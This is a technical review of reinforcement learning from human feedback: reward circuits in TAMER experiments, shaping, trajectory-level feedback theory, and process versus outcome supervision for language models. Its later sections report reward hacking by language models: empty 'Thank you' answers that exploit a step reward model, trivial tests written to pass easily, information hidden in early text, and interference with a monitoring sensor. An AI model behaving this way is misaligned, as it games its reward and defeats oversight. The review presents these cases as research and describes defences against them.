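Here $s'$ is the square that action $a$ leads to. The frog takes the action with the highest value in the brackets. Since the program makes about 40 such sweeps between moves, the frog's behaviour is nearly always close to optimal for the current reward model. Differences in behaviour under different discount factors therefore reflect what the frog is trying to maximise more than how well it does so.

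Each worker trained a frog with one of five discount factors: 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. After Knox and Stone excluded unusable sessions, each group had 7 to 10 trainers. A session ended when the frog had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps.

Success fell as γ rose. Significantly fewer frogs reached the water all five times with γ = 0.9 or γ = 1 than with γ = 0, but the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 was not significant. The groups are too small to show exactly which value of γ makes performance start to fall, but the trend fits the Mountain Car result.

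At each discount factor γ, every frog that never reached the water had received a higher ratio of positive to negative reward than any frog that did. The ratio that separated the two groups fell as γ rose. This pattern makes sense if generous praise gave the frogs a reason to stay away from the water, where the rewards stopped, but it would be hard to explain if praise simply followed good performance.

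The grid world has so few squares that Knox and Stone could search each finished reward model for positive circuits. They found at least one in 35 of the 42 models, or 83%, although the overview of the same article gives 86.6%. With γ = 1, the agents using these 35 models would all have circled. With lower discount factors, the same circuits may have been harmless.

Some trainers did change their approach. With γ = 0, all trainers gave mostly positive reward, but with γ = 0.99 or 1, most gave mostly negative reward. One trainer in the γ = 0.9 group reported that only the punishment key seemed to work. Even so, half the trainers who gave mostly negative reward left a positive circuit somewhere in the grid.

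### Making the goal lead back to the start

The simplest way to avoid circuits is to make every reward negative, so that the agent does best by finishing as soon as possible. But then any ending will do, so if a pit is closer than the water, the agent will jump into the pit. This also prevents the trainer from telling the agent which endings are good.

Knox and Stone instead change what happens at the goal. In the original, episodic task, reaching the water ends the run, and the agent expects no further reward. In the continuing version, the agent treats reaching the water as a move back to the start, where it can earn more praise. The trainer sees the same thing on screen in both versions.

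Treating the task as continuing removes the penalty for finishing. Adding the same positive amount $c$ to every reward in a continuing task raises the value of every state by $c/(1-\gamma)$, so the best policy stays the same. A trainer who is equally generous to all actions therefore does no harm. In an episodic task, the same change favours longer runs.

In the earlier example, suppose the goal takes the robot to a starting point two steps from where it stood, and the trainer gives +1 for each step back. Going through the goal is now a three-step loop that earns +3, +1 and +1. With γ = 0.9, this loop is worth (3 + 0.9 + 0.81) / (1 − 0.729), or about 17.4, far more than the 4.02 for circling.

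The trainer still has to praise the route to the goal. If the starting point were 19 steps away and the trainer gave no reward for those steps, going through the goal would be worth only about 3.4, and the robot would go back to circling. With +1 for each of the 19 steps, going through the goal would be worth about 12.3. Praising every correct step therefore helps in a continuing task, even though it causes the problem in an episodic one.

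Knox and Stone repeated the experiment in the grid world with 20 to 23 trainers per group, and performance no longer fell as γ rose from 0 to 0.99. The γ = 0.99 group had the highest proportion of fully successful frogs. Only the γ = 1 group did worse, as expected, because the sum of rewards has no limit when a task never ends and every future reward counts in full.

Myopic agents can also reach the water, but far-sighted ones did better when Knox and Stone changed the starting square or blocked the route. They first placed each successful frog on ten squares away from the best route. In the γ = 0.99 group, 18 of 19 frogs reached the water from all ten, and frogs with lower discount factors did so less often. Next, they blocked the route two squares before the water. Nine of the 19 frogs found another way, compared with one of 14 with γ = 0.9 and none with lower values. The far-sighted frogs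 seem to have learned where the water was, while the others had mostly learned which way to turn on each square. However, frogs with different discount factors may have explored different squares during training, which could have affected the comparison.

### Where this remedy falls short

VI-TAMER can update every square between moves because there are only 30. In larger tasks, most algorithms concentrate on states near the agent's current position. Knox and Stone imitated this with a planner that simulated 40-move sequences from the frog's current square and updated only the squares along the way. They kept γ at 0.99.

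The frogs now did much worse, even in the continuing task. They took a median of 250 steps to reach the water for the first time, compared with 70 for frogs trained with VI-TAMER. This is probably because all values start at zero. Praise raises the values of squares near the frog, while squares that the planner has not reached stay at zero, so the frog stays close to where it has already been. The trainer never gets to praise the squares near the water, so the model gets no data showing that they are better.

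Giving unknown squares high initial values would encourage the frog to explore, but Knox and Stone warn that a trainer would have to watch it ignore feedback for a long time. With the local planner, the continuing task was no longer clearly better than the episodic one.

Mountain Car gave a more favourable result. When Knox and Stone turned it into a continuing task with the frozen reward models, performance improved at every discount factor from 0.3 upwards. But performance still fell steadily as the discount factor rose above 0.7, and it was especially poor above 0.9.

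In the last experiment, Knox and Stone added a pit closer to the start than the water. Falling into it ended the run in the episodic version and sent the frog back to the start in the continuing one. VI-TAMER again did significantly better in the continuing version. In the episodic version, a larger share of frogs reached the water at least ten times with the weaker, local planner than with VI-TAMER. They suspect that the weaker planner was less likely to find the positive circuits, which earn reward without reaching the water.

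They recommend using myopic learning in practical applications for now and researching far-sighted learning in continuing tasks. This advice is cautious but reasonable, because the good results with γ = 0.99 come from a small grid where the program could plan almost perfectly.

### Why people reward the loop

The preference for praise does not explain why trainers reward steps in a way that lets an agent gain reward by circling. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) tested two possible explanations in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*. Teachers might intend praise as an incentive that the learner should try to collect, or as a signal that the learner should interpret as meaning the action was correct.

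The two ideas often lead to the same feedback. A teacher who wants a dog to press one of several levers would reward the correct one in either case. The ideas differ when the dog has to take several steps and can go back to earlier ones. A teacher who uses feedback as an incentive should avoid rewarding the dog for walking in a loop. A teacher who uses it as a signal doesn't need to worry about the loop, because a learner that already knows a step is correct gains nothing by repeating it.

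Participants taught virtual dogs to walk from the bottom left to the top right of a three-by-three grid. The left column and top row formed a path to a house, and the other four squares were a garden that the dogs had to avoid. After each step, participants moved a slider between −1 and 1. Five labels marked the scale: a mild shock, a scolding, nothing, praise and a few treats.

In the loop the researchers chose in advance, the dog walks two squares up and one to the right along the path, two squares down through the garden, and then left, back to the start. A teacher who gave +1 for every correct step and −1 for every wrong one would praise the three steps along the path and the step out of the garden and punish the two steps down, for a total of +2.

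In the first experiment, 39 participants judged 24 isolated steps, each taken by a different dog, that together covered every possible move. Thirty-six participants gave feedback that added up to a positive total for the loop. Most also said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing, so they did not think the punishment would outweigh the praise.

Judging unrelated steps by different dogs is an unusual way to teach, so in a second experiment 37 participants taught one dog for eight imaginary days. The dog was scripted to improve over the first five days, walk the correct route on the next two and take the loop on the last. Twenty-four participants still gave the loop a positive total reward, although they rewarded correct steps less as the days went on.

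This decline suggested that teachers might eventually stop rewarding the loop. Ho and colleagues therefore gave another 41 participants a dog that performed perfectly for seven days before taking the loop.

| What participants saw before the loop | Participants | Average total for the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Separate steps by different dogs | 39 | +1.20 |
| One dog, with two perfect days | 37 | +0.67 |
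| One dog, with seven perfect days | 41 | +0.19, not clearly above zero |

After seven perfect days, the loop no longer reliably earned a net reward. But participants still rewarded the correct steps on the way to the house, so other loops could have continued to earn one. A real reward-maximising dog would also have had plenty of time to find the loop before the rewards fell.

The labels on the slider do not seem to explain the results. When Ho and colleagues repeated the first experiment with only physical labels, such as a tap and a biscuit, 36 of 40 participants created a positive circuit. With only verbal labels, 35 of 40 did.

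The fineness of the scale does not seem to be the cause either. Knox and Stone's trainers had two keys and the dog trainers had a continuous slider, yet both groups created circuits, because their judgements of single steps were added up. The slider may have made less difference than it appears to, since 79% of the responses in the first dog experiment were at or very close to one of the five labelled points.

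### Whether teachers adapt to the learner

A scripted dog can't exploit anyone's rewards. For the third set of experiments in the 2019 article, Ho and colleagues replaced the script with six learning algorithms. Four tried to maximise reward. The other two treated feedback as evidence about which policy the teacher wanted:

$$P(\pi^* \mid \text{feedback}) \propto P(\pi^*) \prod_t P(f_t \mid s_t, a_t, \pi^*) .$$

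Here $\pi^*$ is a possible target policy and $f_t$ is the feedback for action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. In one version, the learner starts with 2,592 equally likely policies, one for each way of assigning a move to every square except the house. Full praise counts 0.88 towards policies that include the praised action and 0.12 towards those that do not. More praise makes the learner more certain, much as in Advise, but gives it no reason to go back and repeat the step.

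Each of the three experiments had 180 participants, 30 per algorithm. They taught the learner for ten days of up to ten steps each, using five buttons instead of the slider. The dog sometimes took a random step in the first experiment, but always followed what it had learned in the second. In the third, the learner was a virtual four-year-old who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

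Participants taught every kind of learner to spend most of its time on the path, but they were much more successful at teaching the full route to the two learners that interpreted feedback as a signal. The reward-maximising learners tended to stay on the path and collect praise without going into the house.

In simulations, a teacher who gave a large reward for reaching the house and moderate punishments for entering the garden or walking backwards could train all six algorithms to complete the task. Human teachers did not switch to this approach, and there was no evidence that they reduced their praise for correct steps more when the learner was exploiting it. In the first experiment, they even gave slightly more praise to learners that could plan, which were the best at finding loops that earned net reward.

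This seems to conflict with Knox and Stone's finding that trainers of far-sighted agents gave mostly negative reward. The two results may be compatible, because Knox and Stone compared total praise and punishment, while Ho and colleagues looked at the reward for the same correct steps, which did not fall in response to the learner's behaviour. An agent that circles makes more wrong moves, so it will receive more punishment even if the trainer's rules stay the same. Trainers may punish a circling agent more often without realising that they also need to praise its good steps less.

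The sessions were also short, with ten days of at most ten steps each. That gave a teacher at most 100 chances to respond, which may be too few to work out how an unfamiliar algorithm uses feedback. Someone who trained the same robot for weeks, or was told how it learns, might do better. But Ho and colleagues note that even people who understand reinforcement learning often create positive circuits by mistake.

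### How well the signal explanation fits

There is strong evidence that people do not design rewards as incentives. Ho and colleagues grouped the 39 participants in the first experiment by their feedback, and only one participant showed the pattern that would suit a reward-maximising dog.

The evidence that people signal whether each action is correct is more mixed. About half of the remaining participants did so. Another large group praised the dog whenever it stepped onto the path, even if it was walking away from the house, and punished it whenever it stepped into the garden. The 2015 analysis put 17 participants in each group and 5 in neither. The 2019 article, which used a different measure of similarity, put 15 in the first group, 16 in the second and 8 in neither.

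The researchers call the second pattern state training. It lets the dog earn praise in an even simpler loop, by walking back and forth between two squares of the path and being praised for every step. Most of these participants had mentioned the house when they described the task beforehand, so misunderstanding the task explains at most part of the pattern. They may have wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path before teaching it where to go. Or they may have assumed the dog could tell path from garden and would apply each lesson to all squares of the same kind.

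Both groups could be communicating something, but one may mean "this square is allowed" and the other "this was the right move". A learner that mistakes one message for the other will learn the wrong thing. Advise and similar methods solve the circuit problem by treating feedback as a label for the action, but they would still misinterpret a teacher who praises every step on the path.

Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) also give a theoretical argument for the signal explanation in *Social is special*. They argue that feedback from another person works best as information about the value of an action. In their example, a mentor praises a student for short, clear sentences. A student who only wanted praise would go back to long sentences once the mentor stopped reading the work, but one who took the praise as information would keep writing short ones, which is usually what a teacher hopes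 for.

Praise and punishment are probably not pure signals, though. If the signals were arbitrary, a shock could mean "correct" and a biscuit "wrong", but, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge, people would find that strange. The experiments also used only one small map, designed so that a natural way of giving signals would create a circuit. They show that people often ignore incentives when teaching, but not how often this causes trouble in ordinary tasks.

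### Feedback that leaves no positive circuit

A designer who wants a far-sighted agent to treat feedback as reward needs feedback that cannot make a loop profitable. Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to construct it in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). Their method, potential-based shaping, gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which might represent how close the agent is to its goal. The agent receives an extra reward for each step from $s$ to $s'$:

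$$F(s,s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s) .$$

With γ = 1, the extra reward is the change in potential. When the agent returns to where it started, the potential is the same as before, so the extra rewards around any loop sum to zero.

In the robot's three-step loop, the first two steps earn +1 each, so by this rule they must raise the potential by 2. The last step returns the robot to its original potential, so its reward should be −2. The trainer gave only −1, so the robot gains 1 each time it completes the loop.

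With discounting, rewards that sum to zero can still have a positive total. If γ = 0.9, the discounted total of +1, +1 and −2 is 1 + 0.9 − 1.62 = 0.28, because the penalty comes last and is discounted most. The factor γ in the formula corrects this. If the potentials of the three places are 0, 1 and 2, the steps earn 0.9, 0.8 and −2, and the discounted total is 0.9 + 0.72 − 1.62 = 0.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding such rewards to a task never changes which policies are optimal, as long as the potential is zero where a run ends. They also proved that no other extra reward based only on a step's states and action guarantees this for every task. Shaping can therefore help an agent learn faster, but the task still needs its own reward for reaching the goal.

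Another kind of feedback that avoids circuits is the advantage of each action under the optimal policy:

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \max_{a'} Q^*(s,a') .$$

No action can be better than the best one, so this number is never positive. An optimal action earns 0, and any other action earns a penalty equal to the long-run reward it gives up. Since no step earns more than 0, the agent can't gain reward by going in a loop. This trainer also doesn't push the agent to end the run as soon as possible, as one who punishes everything would, because correct steps carry no penalty and jumping into the pit carries a large one.

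Optimal advantages are in fact a case of potential-based shaping. If $V^*(s)$ is the highest expected return from state $s$ and $r$ is the task's own reward, then in a task where each action leads to a known next state,

$$A^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s) .$$

This is the original reward plus a shaping reward with $V^*$ as the potential. The same equation holds for the advantages that COACH assumes, with the value of the current policy in place of $V^*$. A single step can have a positive advantage, but as long as the trainer judges every step against the same policy, the advantages cannot make a loop rewarding overall unless the task's own rewards already do.

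Optimal advantages require no feedback for correct steps and carefully measured punishment for mistakes, but most trainers praise correct steps freely. The dog trainers' scale did allow them to make the total for the six-step loop negative. If they had given 0.2 for each correct step, 0 for moving within the garden and −1 for entering it, the loop would have earned 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 − 1 + 0 + 0.2 = −0.2.

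It may be easier to have the program calculate the reward for each step. A person could rate how close the agent is to finishing, as in reward sketching, and the program could use that rating as the potential and reward only the changes in it. An agent that walked away and came back would then gain nothing. This works only if the person gives the same state the same rating each time. If the rating for a position rises from 5 to 6 while the agent is circling, the changes no longer cancel, and the agent again gains reward by going in a loop.

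## Judging the whole trajectory compared with judging each step

Positive circuits arise when an agent adds up praise for separate steps. A person who scores the whole run can avoid this by giving a low score to a run in which the robot circles without reaching its goal. But the agent then has to work out which steps earned the score.

Asking for fewer judgements also has practical advantages. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, point out that a person asked to score every moment of a self-driving car's journey might refuse or take too long. They also suggest that people rating a user interface may lose patience and become more negative as they receive more requests, in which case the number of requests would affect the ratings.

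### From one score to a reward for each step

Efroni and colleagues assume that the score is the undiscounted sum of the rewards for the agent's actions, each of which varies randomly around an average. The program sees which actions the agent took in which states, but not the reward for any of them. If the agent took action $a$ in state $s$ a total of $d(s,a)$ times, and the average reward for doing so is $r(s,a)$, then the expected score is

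$$\mathbb{E}[V] = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\, r(s,a) .$$

The program knows the counts but not the rewards, so each scored run gives it one linear equation.

Suppose a robot moves between two places, A and B, and its reward depends only on where it is. In the first run it visits A twice and B once, and the person gives the run 1.0. In the second it visits A once and B twice, and the person gives it 0.8. Then

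$$2r_A + r_B = 1.0, \qquad r_A + 2r_B = 0.8 ,$$

and the only solution is $r_A$ = 0.4 and $r_B$ = 0.2. Two scores for whole runs have produced a reward for each place.

Real scores contain errors, so the equations rarely agree. If the robot then visits A three times and the person scores that run 1.3 instead of the expected 1.2, no pair of rewards fits all three scores. Least squares gives the pair with the smallest sum of squared errors, here about 0.43 for A and 0.18 for B.

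The method fails when the runs are too similar. If the robot visits A once and B once in every run, and every run scores 0.6, the program learns only that $r_A + r_B$ = 0.6. The rewards could be 0.4 and 0.2, or 0.6 and 0, or 0 and 0.6, and more runs of the same kind would not help. To get an answer anyway, Efroni and colleagues add a small penalty for large rewards:

$$\hat r = \arg\min_r \sum_k \Big( \sum_{s,a} d_k(s,a)\, r(s,a) - V_k \Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)^2 .$$

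Here $k$ indexes the runs and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, this splits the credit equally, just under 0.3 for each place. The predicted total stays about right as long as the robot visits A and B equally often. But a new policy that visited A twice and skipped B might earn anything from 0 to 1.2, and the model would predict a little under 0.6.

The agent therefore has to seek out runs that separate the rewards. One of the algorithms by Efroni and colleagues chooses the policy with the highest predicted score plus a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus is proportional to

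$$\sqrt{d^\top M^{-1} d}, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_k d_k d_k^\top ,$$

where $d$ lists the visits that the policy would make on average and $d_k$ lists those of run $k$. After ten runs with one visit to each place, and with $\lambda$ = 2, this quantity is 0.30 for another run of the same kind and 1.04 for a run with two visits to A. The bonus thus steers the robot towards the run that would settle the question. Finding the best policy under this rule can take too much computation, so a second algorithm adds random noise to the estimated rewards and plans as usual. The noise is larger where the estimates are less certain, so the agent still explores.

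Lancewicki and Mansour (2025), in *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback*, estimate the expected score of a whole run in which the agent takes a given action in a given state, instead of estimating step rewards. The score includes rewards earned before the agent reached that state, but these add the same expected amount for every action because the action cannot have affected them.

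At the junction from the earlier sections, with $\gamma$ = 1, corridor A was worth 0.5 and corridor B was worth 2. If the robot earns 0.3 on average on its way to the junction, runs through A will average 0.8 and runs through B 2.3, so B still leads by 1.5. However, the reward earned before the junction varies from run to run, so the program needs more runs to detect the difference.

### The price of seeing only the total

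Theorists measure this disadvantage as regret, which is how much less total reward the agent earns while learning than it would by always following the best policy. In the table, $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, $H$ the number of steps in a run and $K$ the number of runs. The bounds leave out constants, logarithmic factors and terms that matter little when $K$ is large.

| Algorithm | Does the program know where actions lead? | Regret with one score per run | Increase over per-step reward |
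|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues, uncertainty bonus | Yes | $SAH\sqrt{K}$ | $\sqrt{SA}$ |
| Efroni and colleagues, random noise | Yes | $(SA)^{3/2}H\sqrt{K}$ | $SA$ |
| Efroni and colleagues, random noise | No | $S^2A^{3/2}H^{3/2}\sqrt{K}$ | $S^{3/2}A\sqrt{H}$ |
| Lancewicki and Mansour | Yes | $H^2\sqrt{SAK}$ | $H$ |
| Lancewicki and Mansour | No | $H^3S\sqrt{AK}$ | $H$ |

The first three rows are compared with $H\sqrt{SAK}$, the best possible regret when the agent sees every reward but has to learn where its actions lead. The last two rows are for a harder setting, in which the rewards may change from run to run, and are compared with the best known results for that setting.

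Every bound grows with the square root of $K$, so the average loss per run shrinks towards zero and the agent eventually learns the task. The increases for Efroni and colleagues are upper limits for particular algorithms and may overstate how much whole-trajectory feedback slows learning. The factor of $H$ in the fourth row is better established, because Lancewicki and Mansour also prove that no algorithm can do much better. Their proof uses tasks that resemble an exam where the student answers $H$ questions and learns only the total mark.

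An extra factor of $H$ in regret becomes a factor of $H^2$ in the number of runs. Under the fourth bound, the agent needs about $H^4SA/\varepsilon^2$ runs to bring the average loss per run below $\varepsilon$, compared with $H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$ when it sees every reward. With 10 steps per run, that is 100 times as many runs. Since each run needs one judgement instead of ten, the person gives about 10 times as many judgements. These figures describe the worst case and assume that scoring a whole run takes as much effort as scoring one step.

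Bounds that grow with the number of states are of little use for a robot with a camera, which may never see the same image twice. *Near-Optimal Regret in Linear MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (2024) proves a bound that does not depend on the number of states, for tasks in which the rewards and the effects of actions are linear functions of known features.

### Whole runs rated on a few levels

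The theory so far requires a numerical score that behaves like a sum. In *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025) instead assume that a person puts each run into one of $K$ ordered levels, numbered from 0 to $K-1$. Earlier work had covered only two levels, such as success and failure.

A list of features $\phi(\tau)$ describes each run $\tau$, and each level $i$ has its own unknown weights $w_i$. The chance of rating $i$ is

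$$P(y = i) = \frac{e^{w_i \cdot \phi(\tau)}}{\sum_j e^{w_j \cdot \phi(\tau)}} .$$

Suppose there are three rating levels and the products $w_i \cdot \phi(\tau)$ for a run are 0, 1 and 2. The chances of the three ratings are then about 9%, 24% and 67%, and the expected rating is about 1.58. The agent uses this expected rating as the reward for the run, so the method treats the coarse ratings as interval data.

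The model does not require the rating to be a sum over steps, so it can represent tasks such as collecting several objects and then reaching an exit, where the value of the last step depends on what the agent did earlier.

Elahi and colleagues prove that regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{N}$, as with numerical scores, if the program knows where actions lead. The proof also assumes that the ratings determine all the weights. This assumption cannot hold as written, because adding the same numbers to every level's weights leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Fixing one level's weights at zero would remove this ambiguity. The bound grows exponentially with the permitted size of the weights. In their experiments, they replaced the uncertainty bonus from the theory with a much simpler one.

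In the experiments, a simulated agent had 50 steps to collect three coins in an 8-by-8 grid and reach a goal without ending up on a dangerous square. A program rated each run on a scale of four or six levels, and the agent learned the task over 6,000 runs. Random errors in the ratings slowed learning. The learning algorithm was given seven features of each run, including whether the agent had picked up each coin and whether it finished at the goal, and had to learn only how they affected the rating. Learning would be harder if the relevant features were not known in advance. The experiments also used no human raters and did not compare coarse ratings with finer scores, so they support learning from coarse ratings of whole runs but do not show that coarse ratings are better.

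### Whether step labels are statistically necessary

Paying people to label every step may be wasteful if one score per run is enough to recover the step rewards. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, learning from each run's total reward requires no more data than learning from step rewards, apart from a factor that grows as a power of the number of steps.

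The conditions matter as much as the result. The agent learns from a fixed collection of runs, which all came from the same policy, and gathers no new ones. Each total is the exact sum of the step rewards. The true reward function is one of the candidates that the program considers. Finally, the recorded runs must cover the states and actions that other policies would reach. For a policy $\pi$, the measure of coverage is

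$$C(\pi) = \max_{h,s,a} \frac{d^{\pi}_h(s,a)}{d^{\text{data}}_h(s,a)} ,$$

where the numerator is the chance that $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$, and the denominator is the same chance for the policy that produced the data. A program that fits a reward model to $n$ totals by least squares then predicts the return of $\pi$ with an error of at most about

$$H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\, \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}} .$$

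Here $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails.

$C$ compares single steps, even though the person scored whole runs. Comparing whole runs could make $C$ much larger. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two possible actions at each, and the actions do not affect which state comes next. If the data come from random choices, any given action is half as likely in the data as under a policy that always takes it, so $C$ = 2. But any given sequence of 20 actions has a chance of only one in 1,048,576, so comparing whole runs would give $C$ = 1,048,576.

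Jia and colleagues show that the smaller number is enough. Errors in the estimated step rewards could cancel within a run, with one step too high and another too low. But if many recorded runs reach the same state in different ways and continue from it in different ways, the errors would have to cancel in every combination. That is only possible if the total error before the state is nearly the same however a run arrives, and the total error after it is nearly the same however the run continues. The program can then also predict the return of a new policy that combines the same pieces in a new order.

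This argument depends on different runs passing through the same states. When a language model writes text, the state is everything written so far, so two answers that differ in their first word never share a state again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of steps then amounts to coverage of whole answers, and $C$ may be as large as the second number in the example. The equivalence between totals and step rewards still holds in theory, but the guarantee becomes very weak for both. The theorem is therefore better evidence about robots, which can reach the same position by different routes, than about language models.

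In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) extend the question to agents that gather their own data. If a single data distribution could cover everything the agent's possible policies reach, their algorithm needs only about $H$ times as much data as a comparable method that sees every reward. But they construct a family of two-step tasks, with $d$ unknown parameters in the reward function, where the gap is much larger. An agent that sees both rewards needs a number of runs that grows as $d^2$, while one that sees only their sum needs a number that grows exponentially with $d$.

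Chen and colleagues also warn against the common approach of fitting a reward model to the totals first and then letting the agent explore according to that model. In the worst case, a wrong model keeps the agent in a region where nothing it does reveals the mistake, so the agent never learns the task however long it trains. Their algorithm instead chooses the reward model and the value estimates together.

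### Process and outcome supervision in language models

When a language model solves a problem in writing, the whole answer is the trajectory and each step of reasoning is an action. Process supervision gives feedback on each step, and outcome supervision gives feedback on the finished answer. The outcome is often just whether the final answer matches the correct one, which a program can check. This check is narrower than a person's judgement of the whole trajectory because it ignores how the model reached the answer.

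In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared supervising final outcomes with supervising each step on school mathematics problems. Both led to similar numbers of wrong final answers, but with outcome supervision alone, more of the correct answers rested on faulty reasoning. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) used labellers' judgements of each step to train a verifier, which scores a model's candidate solutions so that a program can pick the best. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), a verifier trained on step labels improved performance by about 8% compared with one trained on outcomes.

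In this comparison, people labelled the steps, whereas a program checked the final answers. A person who marks a step as wrong contributes mathematical knowledge that the answer check lacks, so some of the gain may come from that knowledge rather than from judging each step.

Because step labels are expensive, researchers have looked for ways to produce them from outcomes. A program can take a partly finished solution, let the model complete it many times and count how often the final answer is right. Based on this count, the reward for the latest step can be either the expected final reward, which is the action value $Q$, or the step's advantage over the model's average behaviour.

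Jia and colleagues prove that using the advantages of any policy as step rewards leaves the best policy unchanged, while using $Q$ values can change it. $Q$ already includes future reward, so adding it up over the steps counts later rewards more than once. For example, suppose one route earns 1 at its first step and nothing at its second, while another earns nothing and then 0.6. The $Q$ values are 1 and 0 on the first route, and 0.6 and 0.6 on the second, so the worse route has the higher total, 1.2 to 1. With advantages measured against a policy that takes the first route, the totals are 0 and −0.4, so the better route has the higher total.

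### Adding up step rewards or taking the lowest

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) attributes the poor record of process supervision in training language models to a similar mistake. The researchers began with a reward model trained on the human step labels from *Let's Verify Step by Step*. When they trained a language model to maximise the sum of the predicted step rewards, it learned to produce steps that discussed the problem without solving it. The reward model rated such steps highly, and each additional one raised the total, much as each lap of a positive circuit does.

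Their remedy is to value a solution by its worst step. Suppose one solution has two planning steps rated 0.9 each and then a mistake rated −0.5, while another has three correct steps rated 0.4 each. The flawed solution scores higher if the ratings are summed (1.3 to 1.2), but lower if each solution is valued by its minimum rating (−0.5 to 0.4). Another planning step rated 0.9 would raise the flawed solution's sum but leave its minimum at −0.5.

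To put this into practice, Cheng and colleagues multiply each step's reward $r_i$ by a weight before the usual calculation:

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\, r_i .$$

With the value they use, $T$ = 0.1, almost all the weight in the flawed solution goes to the mistake, and the three rewards become roughly 0, 0 and −0.5. Every step up to and including the mistake then has a return of about −0.5, and any later steps have a return of about 0.

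The experiments used about 8,000 mathematics problems and three base models from the Qwen family. With summed rewards, training of the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, its average score on five tests was about 30, down from 39.5 before training. With the minimum reward instead of the sum, training stayed stable for more than 200 updates.

The table gives average scores on the five tests. "Outcome only" means a reward for a correct final answer. "Both" means step rewards on every problem, plus a check of the final answer on a tenth of the problems.

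| Base model | Before training | Outcome only | Steps only, minimum | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Models trained with step rewards alone did about as well as those trained with outcome rewards, and they learned faster. On one test, they needed only about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy. This fits the idea that more detailed feedback makes it easier to assign credit.

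The best result, 53.3, is ahead almost entirely because of one test, a set of competition problems called AMC23. Accuracy on it was 82.5% with both kinds of reward and 60% with either kind alone. On the other four tests, the three methods averaged between 45.3 and 46.0. The other two base models also did best with both kinds of reward, so the combination probably does help, but by less than the 53.3 suggests.

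Taking the minimum delays exploitation but doesn't prevent it. In every experiment with step rewards alone, the model eventually exploited another loophole. Around update 270, the model in the middle row began to give empty or irrelevant answers such as "Thank you." The reward model gave these answers high marks because it reads from left to right and rates each step without access to what follows. Taking the minimum doesn't prevent this, since adding a step can never raise the minimum and a one-line answer has few steps that could lower it. The scores in the table come from the best saved version of each model, before this kind of damage. Checking a tenth of the final answers was enough to keep the training shown for the middle row stable.

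### Short-sighted agents and far-sighted approval

An alternative to taking the minimum of the step rewards is not to combine them at all. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes training that is deliberately short-sighted. The agent learns to choose each action for that action's own reward, as in TAMER, and rewards from later steps never count toward earlier actions. Each action's reward includes the approval of an overseer, who considers what the action is likely to lead to.

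TAMER relies on the trainer's foresight in the same way, but MONA is meant as a safety measure against multi-step reward hacking, in which an early action makes a later reward easier to get and the overseer may not notice anything wrong.

One of the test environments is test-driven development, where a language model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Suppose the reward for passing the tests is 1, and the model's program passes thorough tests 60% of the time and trivial ones every time. An agent that looks ahead will write trivial tests. Under MONA, the reward for writing the tests is the overseer's approval of them, perhaps 0.8 for thorough tests and 0.1 for trivial ones. The agent then writes thorough tests, because later rewards can't make up for the lost approval.

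The other two environments are loan application processing and a grid world. In the first, a model can hide information in its early text that later helps it earn reward from a biased evaluation. In the second, an agent can interfere with the sensor that monitors it. Ordinary reinforcement learning led to hacking over several steps in these settings, and MONA prevented it without requiring the overseer to detect it.

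A MONA agent also misses good strategies that the overseer does not recognise. If a set of tests would lead to a much better program but looks odd to the overseer, the agent has no incentive to write it. An agent that learned from the final result could discover by trial and error that the tests help. How much performance is lost depends on how well the overseer judges long-term consequences, as with TAMER's trainers.

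MONA also does not prevent reward hacks that take only one step. A reward model that gives high marks to "Thank you" would mislead a short-sighted agent as easily as a far-sighted one.

### Hindsight, foresight and errors in the reward model

The best argument for judging whole runs is that the person can see many of a step's consequences instead of having to predict them. A trainer who does not know about the dead end will praise the robot for entering corridor A, but will notice at the end of the run that it got stuck. This advantage disappears if the harm does not show by the end of the run, or if the run is so long that the person forgets the important moment.

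However, each judgement of a whole trajectory gives little information about any one step. According to the theory, the extra data needed is a modest power of the run's length in favourable cases and far more in unfavourable ones. Consistent with this, Cheng and colleagues found that models trained with step rewards learned in fewer updates. A single score therefore suits a short run with varied behaviour much better than a long run that always follows the same pattern.

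Judging whole runs can also lead to circuits if a reward model converts the scores into step rewards. For example, if the robot visits A and B once in every run and scores 0.6 each time, the model may split the credit and assign B almost 0.3, even though the true rewards are 0.6 for A and 0 for B. An agent that can stay at B will then receive almost 0.3 from the model for every extra visit, although no person has praised it for staying there. A low score from a person for one of these new runs will correct the model, but if the model is frozen, the agent can keep collecting the false reward.

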